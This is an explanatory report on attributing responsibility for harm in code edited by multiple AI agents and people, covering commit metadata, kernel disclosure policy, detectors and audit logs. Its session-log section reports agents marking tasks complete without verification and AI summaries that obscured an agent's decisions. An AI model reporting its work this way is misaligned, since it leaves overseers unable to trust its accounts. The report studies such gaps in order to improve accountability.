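# Assigning responsibility for harm in work edited by many AI agents and people

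## How shared work is made, and four meanings of responsibility

Software and documents now often pass through many editors, some human and some automated. For example, one company's AI system writes code, another company's system revises it, an automated tool updates it overnight, and an employee then releases the result. If the result does harm, the injured person, an insurer or a court has to establish who changed what, which change caused the harm and who should pay. These questions are older than AI. Political theorists asked them about government departments, and accident investigators asked them about nuclear plants and aircraft. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

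Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step work, such as editing files and running tests, with little human input. The company that supplies a coding, reviewing or writing agent is its vendor. A vendor may run its agent on a model trained by another company, the model developer. The customer is the organisation that uses agents on its own code or documents and releases the result. A customer can easily have agents from several vendors working on the same files. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits up a request and hands the parts to specialist agents from other companies, without a human choosing the combination.

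### From task to release

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores the history of every file. Work starts with a task, often a short written description of a bug or a new feature. The person or agent who takes the task opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched. Each set of changes saved on the branch is a commit, which has a message and a named author. The message may end in trailers, labelled lines that can name other contributors. When the branch looks ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits into the main version.

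Automated checks then run as part of continuous integration (CI). CI tests and formats code without anyone asking each time, and it may also update the outside libraries a program depends on. Reviewers read the changes to the code, comment on them, and sometimes add commits. Someone with the authority approves the pull request and merges it. An ordinary merge keeps the commits separate, while a squash merge combines them into one. Release, or deployment, makes the new version available to users.

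*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) uses the published documentation of four coding agents to divide this route into nine events: task assignment, planning, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. The products differ in how far along the route an agent may go. GitHub's cloud agent writes commits and opens pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve a pull request by itself if the risk is below a threshold that a person set beforehand. Simpler bots have worked on the same route for about a decade. Dependabot proposes upgrades to outside libraries, and a study cited by Farrag and Saber found that 2,904 JavaScript projects accepted 65 per cent of its security-related pull requests.

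### An invented example: the deleted photos

The following case is fictional. A photo-storage company wants to delete duplicate photos from its users' accounts, and an employee gives the task to an agent from Vendor A.

1. Vendor A's agent writes the deletion routine. The routine compares photos in pairs with the help of an open-source comparison library, and deletes one of the two when the library reports a match. The agent adds a guard so that the routine never deletes the last copy: before each deletion the routine makes its own check that another readable copy will remain, and if it cannot confirm one, it deletes nothing.
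2. Vendor B's review agent removes the guard as redundant. The library raises an error whenever it meets a file it cannot read, and the routine then skips the pair, so an unreadable file never reaches the deletion step.
3. A dependency bot, part of the company's CI automation, upgrades the library on the same branch. The new version no longer raises the error. It treats unreadable files as empty, and so reports any two of them as identical.
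4. The tests pass, because none of them includes an unreadable file. The employee approves the pull request and squash merges it, which leaves one commit in the main version where the branch had three.

After release, the routine runs on photos in a camera format that users' devices can display but the library cannot open. The library reports false matches, so the routine deletes photos that had no duplicate, and users lose photos worth €90,000.

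Two of these changes combined to make the routine dangerous, as becomes plain when each is tried without the other.

| | Old version of the library | New version of the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard kept** | The error stops the deletion. No loss. | The library reports a false match, but the guard stops the deletion. No loss. |
| **Guard removed** | The error stops the deletion. No loss. | The library reports a false match and nothing stops the deletion. Photos lost. |

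Neither the guard's removal nor the upgrade would have done the harm alone, so each is a but-for cause, meaning an event without which the harm would not have happened. The review agent relied on a fact about the library that was true at the time. The bot installed a version that would not have caused any photos to be lost if the code had still been as Vendor A's agent left it. The employee's approval and the deletion routine itself are also but-for causes, because the photos would still exist if either had been absent.

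### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the lost photos?" has more than one correct answer because "responsible" has more than one meaning. The standard illustration is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the ship's safety (it was his job) and for its loss (he caused it), though he held the storms responsible. *Hart on Responsibility*, a study of Hart's work, lists the four senses that Hart drew from the story: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. For shared code, it helps to split liability into moral and legal liability and to treat capacity as one of the conditions for moral blame, which leaves causal, role, moral and legal responsibility.

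Causal responsibility means only that something contributed to the outcome, which isn't by itself a reason to criticize anyone. A storm or a software library can be causally responsible. In the photo case, the guard's removal, the upgrade, the maintainers' decision to change how the library treats unreadable files, and the approval all contributed.

Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job or an undertaking, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The employee had the job of judging the pull request. Somebody at the company set up the dependency bot and decided which branches it was allowed to change. Vendor B sold a review service and took on whatever duties came with the sale. People can fail in a role without causing harm. For example, a reviewer who approves a pull request without reading it has failed in that role even if nothing breaks.

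Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), drawing on earlier philosophers, says that a person is morally responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among suitable alternatives. The employee could have refused the pull request, so the harder question is whether they knew enough. The changes on the screen showed that a guard had been removed and a version number had increased, but not how the new version handled unreadable files. Whether the employee deserves blame depends on whether a careful engineer would have checked, and engineers could reasonably disagree about that.

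Legal responsibility determines who must pay, and it depends on contracts and on liability rules that vary by country. These rules are fairly uniform in not treating an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot compensate anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this for American law. The €90,000 must therefore come from people or companies, or else the users bear the loss. A party can also be legally responsible without being to blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake.

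### Many hands

The photo case is a small instance of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. In Thompson's view, both distort what responsibility means, and it is better to ask what each person caused and chose.

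In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to computing and added three more barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as a fact of life that nobody has to answer for, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. All four barriers are easy to find in the photo case. For example, Vendor B could call the new library's behaviour a bug, and the library's maintainers could say that they gave the code away free. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

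In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call the conclusion that individual responsibility falls short "too quick". Thompson also came to stress how much responsibility can still be assigned to individuals. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observes that a great deal depends on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions when they drilled the well. Likewise, nobody in the photo case single-handedly caused "the loss of €90,000 of photos", but somebody did let a bot change a library in a program that deletes users' files, with no test for unreadable ones. Thompson also argues that executives can be responsible without having foreseen the particular slip, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent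 official should expect them. Upgrades that quietly change a library's behaviour are one such pattern.

Thompson concedes that this reply has a limit, because the harm may still be larger than all the individual faults together, even after everyone has received a fair share of blame. Thompson's remedy is that after a failure, an organisation should name particular people to watch over its structure and correct it, so that somebody is clearly responsible if it fails again. The photo company had people who answered for single changes, but nobody who answered for how its agents' and bots' changes fitted together.

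### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands comes from the number of editors, and would arise even if they were all human. Matthias describes a different problem that can arise with a single machine. The operator is responsible for the consequences when a machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Both rules assume that somebody can predict what the machine will do, which fails for a machine that learns from experience. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that teaches itself which terrain is safe and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer can fairly say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, because the decision relied on data the vehicle had gathered on Mars. If blame requires control, nobody can be blamed for the accident, and this is called the responsibility gap.

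Vendor B's review agent nearly fits the description, because no programmer at Vendor B or at the model developer wrote a rule telling it to remove this kind of guard. But the Mars vehicle acts before anybody can check its decision. The review agent's decision sat in a pull request, as a few lines of readable text, until a person accepted it.

Maximilian Kiener (2024) gives a more general reply in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. For Kiener, a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if that person caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who drives carefully but, by bad luck, runs over a child. Nobody should punish the driver, but the parents may demand an account of what happened, and the driver would wrong them by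 dismissing the death as none of his business. By this test, the photo company's users could call on several people to explain themselves, including the employee, whoever configured the bot, and staff at Vendor B.

Kiener's argument is best read as changing the question from who is to blame to who owes an explanation. It shows that people owe explanations, but Kiener acknowledges that this differs from deserving blame or having to pay, so someone who thinks nobody is to blame for the review agent's choice can accept the whole argument. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist. He argues that some are welcome because a machine can take over tragic choices that would burden any human who made them, but that reason hardly applies to deleting duplicate photos.

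### The moral crumple zone

If a person must approve what an agent proposes, there is always somebody to hold responsible, but that may be the wrong person. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology instead of its operator.

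One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when recovering from the stall required lowering it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the design of the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news reports began with the pilots and mentioned only further down, if at all, that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

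The photo company's employee is in a similar position. The employee saw that the tests passed and that a review agent had already reviewed the change. After the squash merge, the main version holds one commit, which the employee approved. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to current AI and argues that a "human in the loop" is often in this position. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends drugs a patient should not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the error.

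Elish says that not every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. The accidents had been investigated for months before the press reported them, and the technicians had no way to know that the machine had failed. Operators seem most likely to be blamed soon after a highly public accident, before anyone has traced the cause.

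Experiments point the same way, although their results seem to conflict. In a study by Peng Liu's team, which the Society for Risk Analysis summarised in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame for a hypothetical car crash when the automation had caused it than when a human driver had. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the reverse in four studies of a bank's lending team. Participants gave a human team member about 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. The results probably differ because Liu's participants were told what had caused the crash, whereas the bank studies left open which teammate had erred. Two of the studies in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham,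 fit this explanation because participants blamed whichever party had broken a rule, and blamed humans and machines equally.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign fault when the law does not let an AI system bear any. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving AI, including a case in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36 per cent gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company behind the system. Many of those jurors had simply scaled up everyone's percentage in proportion, but 26 of 95 allocations gave the user or the victim more blame than proportional scaling would have. In much of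 American law, a victim's share of the fault is deducted from their compensation.

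## What a commit says about who made it

Anyone trying to find out who changed the photo company's code would probably start with its commits. Every commit includes names, but Git doesn't check that they are true, and agents from different vendors fill them in differently.

### Names and trailers

A Git commit has an author field and a committer field. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever saved it to the project's history in its current form. They are usually the same person, but they can differ. In the Linux kernel project, for example, many contributors email their changes to a maintainer. When the maintainer adds a change to Git, the contributor is the author and the maintainer is the committer.

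By default, Git fills in the names and email addresses on a commit from settings on the computer, and anyone can enter somebody else's name and address there. An agent running on an employee's laptop may commit under the employee's name because it uses the employee's settings. Signed commits are harder to forge, but signing is optional.

Trailers are even easier to change, because they are ordinary text.

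| Entry | What it means | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | This person or agent wrote the change. | Whoever creates the commit |
| Committer | This person, agent or platform saved the change in its current form. | Whoever creates the commit, or the platform if someone uses its merge button |
| Co-authored-by | This person or agent also contributed. | Anyone who can edit the message, without the named party's consent |
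| Signed-off-by | This person certifies that they may submit the change under the project's licence. | Technically anyone, but the kernel's rules allow only humans |
| Assisted-by | An AI system or a specialised analysis tool helped. | The person submitting the change, or their agent |

Someone who adds a Signed-off-by line to a commit certifies, roughly, that they wrote the change or received it from a legitimate source, and that they have the right to submit it. The full terms are in the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that kernel developers adopted in 2004 and many other projects have since copied. Signing off is easy to mistake for approval, but the certificate doesn't cover the quality of the code, so a developer could truthfully sign off on a routine that deletes the wrong photos.

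### What the squash merge leaves behind

Suppose that Vendor A's agent opened the photo company's pull request. Suppose also that the company's code platform credits whoever opened a pull request as the author of the squashed commit, and lists the other contributors as co-authors. The main version would then contain something like this:

```
Author:     Vendor A Agent <agent@vendor-a.example>
Committer:  Code Platform <noreply@platform.example>

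Delete duplicate photos

* Add deletion routine with last-copy guard
* Remove redundant guard
* Upgrade comparison library

Co-authored-by: Vendor B Reviewer <review@vendor-b.example>
Co-authored-by: Dependency Bot <bot@ci.example>
```

The commit lists all three automated contributors but not which changes each one made. It omits the employee who approved and merged the work.

The code in a squashed commit is more misleading than the names, because it contains only the net difference between the main version before and after the merge. Vendor A's agent added the guard on the branch and Vendor B's agent removed it there, so the main version never contained a guard. Someone who looked only at the code and author field in the main version's history would find a deletion routine with no guard, attributed to Vendor A's agent. The only hint of what happened is the line "Remove redundant guard",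 which the employee could have deleted while tidying the commit message.

If the employee had squashed the branch on their own computer, Git would by default have put the employee's name in both the author and committer fields, with no trailers unless somebody typed them. The same code would then seem to be entirely the employee's work. In either case, the pull request's page may still show the three original commits, depending on what the platform keeps.

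### What vendors do by default

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent puts its own name in the author field and lists the person who gave it the task as a co-author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the commit in the user's name and adds a trailer naming Claude as co-author. To count agents' commits in *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) identified Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by the accounts in the author field, and Claude Code by its trailer. They left out OpenAI's Codex because neither method identified its commits.

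Customers can change some of these defaults. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor users and administrators can turn off its commit trailer. A missing trailer may therefore mean that no agent was involved, that the vendor doesn't add one, or that a user or administrator turned it off.

These differences matter when several vendors' agents share a branch. If Vendor A followed Copilot's convention and Vendor B followed Claude Code's, searching the author field for agents would find Vendor A's commit but not Vendor B's. Vendor B's commit, which removed the guard, would list the employee who set up the review agent as its author.

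In 2026, Microsoft repeatedly changed whether its code editor, Visual Studio Code, credits AI in commits by default. The editor's release notes *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) announced a setting that adds a co-author trailer to commits containing AI-generated code. Users could apply it to code from Copilot's chat and agent modes, or to all AI-generated code, including short completions. The setting was off by default and affected only commits made inside the editor. The release notes for version 1.118, dated 29 April, then announced that the editor would credit Copilot by default for chat and agent work.

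Many users complained that Microsoft had communicated the change badly, and several said that the trailer named Copilot when they had not used it at all, according to heise online's *WTF*. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that one user worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved. A developer on the project replied that there had been no ill intent and that some customers expected the feature. Microsoft then turned the default off again. The Visual Studio Code notes for version 1.119, dated 6 May, don't mention the reversal.

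Horikawa and colleagues report that this default changed in three consecutive releases, so an investigator needs to know which version of the editor someone was using before relying heavily on the trailer. Its absence from a March 2026 commit is weak evidence that Copilot was not involved, and its presence in a commit from early May is weak evidence that Copilot was involved.

### The Linux kernel's rule

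The Linux kernel's developers separate certifying a change from disclosing that AI helped to make it. The kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." The human who submits a change must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility. An Assisted-by trailer discloses the use of AI. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy shipped with Linux 7.0 after the maintainer Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus at the 2025 Maintainers Summit.

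An earlier proposal, *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (July 2025), would have had assistants identify themselves with Co-developed-by, the trailer that kernel developers use for joint authors. The kernel requires joint authors to sign off too, which may be one reason the idea did not last. By December 2025, the draft policy *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* used Assisted-by instead, followed by the agent's name and exact model version.

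That requirement led to a dispute in July 2026. Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, complained on the mailing list that the project's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule, but proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" so that reviewers would still know to take special care.

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a model's developer over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet said he could not guess whether either would ever prove useful. In a message that Chehab (2026) quotes, another developer, Theodore Ts'o, pointed out that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are not public.

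The developers also disagreed about whether to require disclosure. Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement because many people ignored it, while Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, wanted to get people to follow it. He didn't mind what name a contributor used and only wanted a signal that an LLM was involved. Koolstra (2026) quotes both.

On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's shorter trailer as a change ready to be adopted. Layton and other reviewers had already endorsed it, but Corbet asked for more opinions because he did not want to set policy without a consensus. Others then approved it too. The documentation in linux-next, the collection of changes intended for coming releases, now requires only "Assisted-by: LLM", plus the names of any specialised analysis tools. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding what the LLM was used for, such as design,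 code or tests, but did not ask for this to be part of the change.

The shorter trailer would be equally true of Vendor A's commit and Vendor B's, so it would not help the photo company establish which vendor's agent removed the guard. The kernel project doesn't need that information because it holds the human submitter responsible for everything in the change, but a company that hopes to recover money from a vendor would need it.

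### Author or tool?

These policies reflect a disagreement about whether an agent should be named as an author. The main argument for naming it is accuracy. If Copilot wrote every line on a branch, a record that lists an employee as sole author is false, and anyone who relies on it will ask the wrong person why the code looks the way it does. Such a record also makes the employee more likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because nothing in the commit shows that somebody else's system made the choices. When agents from several vendors work together, readers also need the agents' names to tell one vendor's work from another's.

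The opposing argument starts from the usual expectation that an author can explain a change, fix it later and answer for it if it goes wrong. Agents can sometimes do the first two, but they can't certify anything legally or pay compensation. On this view an agent is more like a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, and nobody lists a compiler as a co-author. Naming the agent could also make the person who submitted the change feel less responsible for checking it. Brauner's complaint about advertising is a smaller objection, but it evidently persuaded people, and Corbet gave it as a reason for the final change.

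A Git commit can accommodate both positions, because it can name an agent as its author and still carry the sign-off of a human who takes responsibility for it. GitHub moved partway towards this in June 2026. Its generated release notes had credited only Copilot for pull requests that the agent opened, but GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced that they would now credit the person who asked for the work "with" Copilot. That person gets recognition and is easier to find if the work fails. For code with several automated editors, recording both names seems clearly better than choosing between them, since the agent's name helps establish what happened and the human's name identifies who accepted the code.

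### Records for individual lines

Even when the names on a commit are accurate, they apply to the whole commit, which may mix lines from an agent with lines from a person. Agent Trace, a draft specification that Cursor published in January 2026, is meant to record authorship line by line. A tool that follows it saves a structured trace file alongside the code's history. For each range of lines, the trace file lists the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown) and can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. The line numbers apply to only one version of the code file, so to look up a line later, a developer uses the command git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then opens the trace for that commit.

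The format is open to any vendor, so Vendor A's and Vendor B's agents could both use it. It would record that Vendor A's agent wrote the deletion routine, but it would be less helpful in showing who removed the guard, because Vendor B's agent only deleted lines and the new version of the file has no lines to label as its work. The draft also leaves each tool's developers to decide where to store traces and how to carry them through a merge. If nobody carries them through the squash merge, they still describe the three original commits, which are not in the main version's history.

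### How often marks are missing

Commits made by agents can lack any mark that says so. In one repository written wholly by language models, only 788 of 2,778 commits (28.4 per cent) were marked as agent work.

In most projects nobody knows what share of commits involved AI. Corbet counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by trailer in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total, and asked what others thought the real figure was. At least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting changes, so the record would have been incomplete even if every contributor had disclosed AI use. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), another kernel developer, described seeing a lot of undisclosed AI code whose submitters strongly denied using AI when asked. Stoakes considered the trailers useful for dealing with people who act in good faith.

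Research datasets can also mislabel who made a change. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset classed as human, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0 per cent. They also describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits named an agent. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right.

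A mark that correctly identifies the agent that opened a pull request can also mislead, because that agent may not have written every line in it. In another study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests had gone through further changes, such as bug fixes.

### Detecting agents without marks

If agents wrote in a recognisable way, an investigator could identify their commits without the marks. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories. They used the marks to label commits as agent or human, then removed the marks and trained several detectors to tell the two groups apart. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

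The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859. Given one agent commit and one human commit picked at random, such a detector has about an 86 per cent chance of giving the agent's commit the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing at random.

That sounds good enough to be useful, but agent commits are rare. They made up 5.9 per cent of the test data. At that share, the best detector had a precision of 0.332, meaning that only a third of the commits it flagged were really agents' work. Its recall was 0.497, so it found about half of the agent commits. For 10,000 commits, this works out as follows:

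| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| **Human commits** | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| **Total** | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only about 6 per cent of human commits, but there are so many human commits that wrong flags outnumber correct ones two to one. If agents had made half of the 10,000 commits and the error rates stayed the same, almost 90 per cent of the flags would be correct.

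Agents may have made some of the 590 commits counted as false alarms. The study counts any commit without a recognised mark as human, including an agent commit whose mark somebody had removed. The true precision could therefore be higher than 0.332, although Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way such errors push their results. The repositories were also mature and public, and a private company's code might look different.

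The balance between agent and human commits also explains why an earlier detector seems to perform better. Taher Ghaleb's AgenTag (August 2026) classifies whole pull requests, using their descriptions, commit messages, code changes and other features. Ghaleb tested it on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. Horikawa and colleagues report that, from commit messages alone, it achieved a weighted F1 of 0.769, a score that combines precision and recall for both groups. Their own detectors achieved a similar 0.780 on a balanced sample. On the full data, their best detector scored 0.919 even though two-thirds of its flags were wrong, because weighted F1 gives more weight to the larger group, and most of the commits were human.

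Both studies found that the text describing a change reveals more about who made it than the code does. In a typical repository, Claude Code's commit messages were 73 words long, compared with 10 for human ones. The best detector's AUC fell to 0.716 when it was given only the code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, its AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, even with the messages included. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's work could probably make it much harder to detect by asking the agent for shorter messages.

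Detectors also perform poorly on agents missing from their training data. When trained without examples from Claude Code, the detector that had done best overall scored 0.524 on that agent, barely above chance. Performance can also change over time. A simpler detector trained on commits from June 2025 scored 0.83 on Copilot's commits in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip may have occurred because fewer of Copilot's commits carried its usual squash-merge text in the spring.

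Even a correct flag wouldn't tell the photo company which agent made a commit, because these detectors only estimate whether some agent did. Ghaleb has separately tried to tell five known agents apart, but only for whole pull requests, which doesn't help when several agents worked on the same one. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors only to decide which commits to review first. Projects that need to know who wrote what should require disclosure and check for it automatically, and vendors should record their agents' work at commit time, in a form that survives later edits and squash merges.

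## Signatures, session logs and audit logs

Signatures and logs are harder to fake than the names on a commit, and some include details that a commit leaves out, such as the instructions an agent received. The photo company might have signed commits, attestations about how it built the program, logs of its agents' sessions, and its code platform's audit log.

### Signed commits

A person or agent signs a commit by using a private key, a long secret number, to compute a signature from the commit's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has since changed even one character in the commit.

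GitHub labels a commit "Verified" when it can verify the commit's signature. In June 2025, a post on the developer blog safnet (2025) showed that a human could put the identity of Copilot's agent on their own commit. The fake had no "Verified" label, but a genuine commit from the agent would have had none either, because the agent couldn't yet sign its commits. It began signing every commit in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

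A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the key signed exactly these contents, but not who wrote the code. An agent on an employee's laptop may sign with the employee's key, and a committer can sign a commit that names somebody else as author. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes an optional setting for the second problem. If a user turns it on, GitHub labels a commit only "Partially verified" when it names them as author but has another person's signature.

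GitHub keeps a permanent record of each successful signature check, so a commit stays verified even after its signer revokes the key. But a signature covers only one commit, and merging can create new commits. GitHub's "rebase and merge" option copies a branch's commits onto the main version without their signatures. When someone squash merges through the website, GitHub signs the new commit with its own key. In the photo case, that signature would prove that the platform made the squashed commit. Any signatures from Vendor A's agent, Vendor B's agent and the bot would remain on the three original commits.

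### Build attestations

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a named identity performed a given step. The in-toto project defines a format for attestations, Sigstore provides tools to sign and publish them, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets security levels that attestations can help demonstrate.

A build attestation covers the step that turns source code into a program people can run. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, it identifies the repository, the exact commit, the automated workflow that did the build and the event that started it. Sigstore also adds an entry to a public log, but only for public repositories, and the photo company would presumably use private ones.

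An attestation could prove that the program that deleted the photos came from the squashed commit, which would rule out tampering between merge and release. It would not show how the commit came about or whether the code was safe. SLSA also rates a program separately from the libraries it depends on, so even the highest level for the program would not cover the new comparison library.

SLSA's newer source track covers the earlier steps. SLSA's *Source* requires the code platform, from level 2 upwards, to issue attestations of who changed a protected branch, when, and which rules the platform enforced. Level 4 requires two trusted people, not agents, to agree to each change, although an organisation may exempt bots such as Dependabot. However, the platform may make no claims about work on an unprotected branch, which is where the photo company's three original commits were. Each platform can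 also choose its own format for these attestations, so records from two platforms are harder to combine.

### Session logs

A session log records an agent's instructions, replies and tool calls (the commands it ran and the files it read or changed). It is the record most likely to show why Vendor B's agent treated the guard as redundant.

Copilot's cloud agent gives each commit a trailer with a permanent link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Like other trailers, it is easy to remove. Since July 2026, enterprises that manage their employees' accounts centrally have also been able to collect session data from Copilot in code editors and on the command line if an administrator turns this on, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

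A session log proves little by itself, because whoever holds it may be able to edit it. *TrajMark* (2026) points out that someone can rewrite the record of an agent's actions without changing the code it produced, so a signature on the code doesn't protect the log. Even an unaltered log can be misread. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions of Copilot's agent on one developer's computer. Of the 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 failed or never finished, and a log that recorded only requests would wrongly suggest that those 40 were made. The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files for them, 186 of them without running any check after the last edit.

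Session logs are often incomplete when people have to save them by hand. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had to record every agent session for an assignment. Three pairs recorded none. Of the 795 commits that agents made, only 48 per cent fell within two hours of a recorded session. Of the 109 saved files, 22 were copies of a chat window that didn't mark who was speaking. Students with a one-week deadline probably keep less complete logs than a company with automatic logging, but these gaps are a good reason to make logging automatic.

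Summaries are a poor substitute for the raw log. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory used Claude Code and Codex to add two test cases to a program that models tritium in fusion reactors. The team found that AI-written summaries of the session logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". This observation comes from only two cases, with no count of how often it happened. A summary of Vendor B's session, for example, might read "removed redundant guard" and omit that the agent had checked only the old version of the library. Bhave and colleagues also found that agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. They recommend using a script to add the raw log to each commit, instead of relying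 on an instruction that the agent might overlook.

### Audit logs and how long they last

A platform's audit log records who did what on the platform and when. For actions by agents, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four main fields:

- `action` is the event, such as creating a pull request.
- `actor_is_agent` is always true for these events.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the session, if the event came from one.
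- `user` is the person who initiated the event.

Audit log entries are good evidence of which account acted, because neither the agent nor the employee writes them. They don't include the agent's reasons. The security company Cantina adds in *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* that GitHub's audit log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot from their own computers.

GitHub keeps its records for very different periods:

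| Record | How long it is available |
|---|---|
| Verification of a signed commit | Permanently |
| Audit log events, including those by agents | 180 days |
| Git events in the audit log, such as pushes | 7 days |
| Copilot session data requested through the API | 48 hours |
| List of recent agent sessions in the control panel | 24 hours |

Customers can keep audit logs and session data longer by sending them to their own storage. The photo company would have to set this up before the loss, and its users might not look for an old photo until the 180 days had passed.

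Another gap would affect the photo company. When someone merges a pull request in a web browser, the Git events that a customer exports don't include the resulting push, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. An investigator with only that export could miss the employee's merge.

### Making logs hard to alter

Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from some data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a chained log, the hash of each entry covers both its own contents and the hash before it:

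*hash of this entry = H(hash of previous entry + contents of this entry)*

Here H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, and the plus sign means joining the two pieces of data together. Three entries from the photo case might look like this, with short invented hashes:

| Entry | Previous hash | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Vendor A's agent adds the guard | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e | Vendor B's agent removes the guard | e94b |
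| 3 | e94b | Dependency bot upgrades the library | 05da |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to blame Vendor A's agent for the removal. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 31f8, which no longer matches the e94b stored in entry 3. The forger could recalculate entry 3 too, but the last hash would then change from 05da. Anyone who had saved 05da elsewhere would know that the log had changed.

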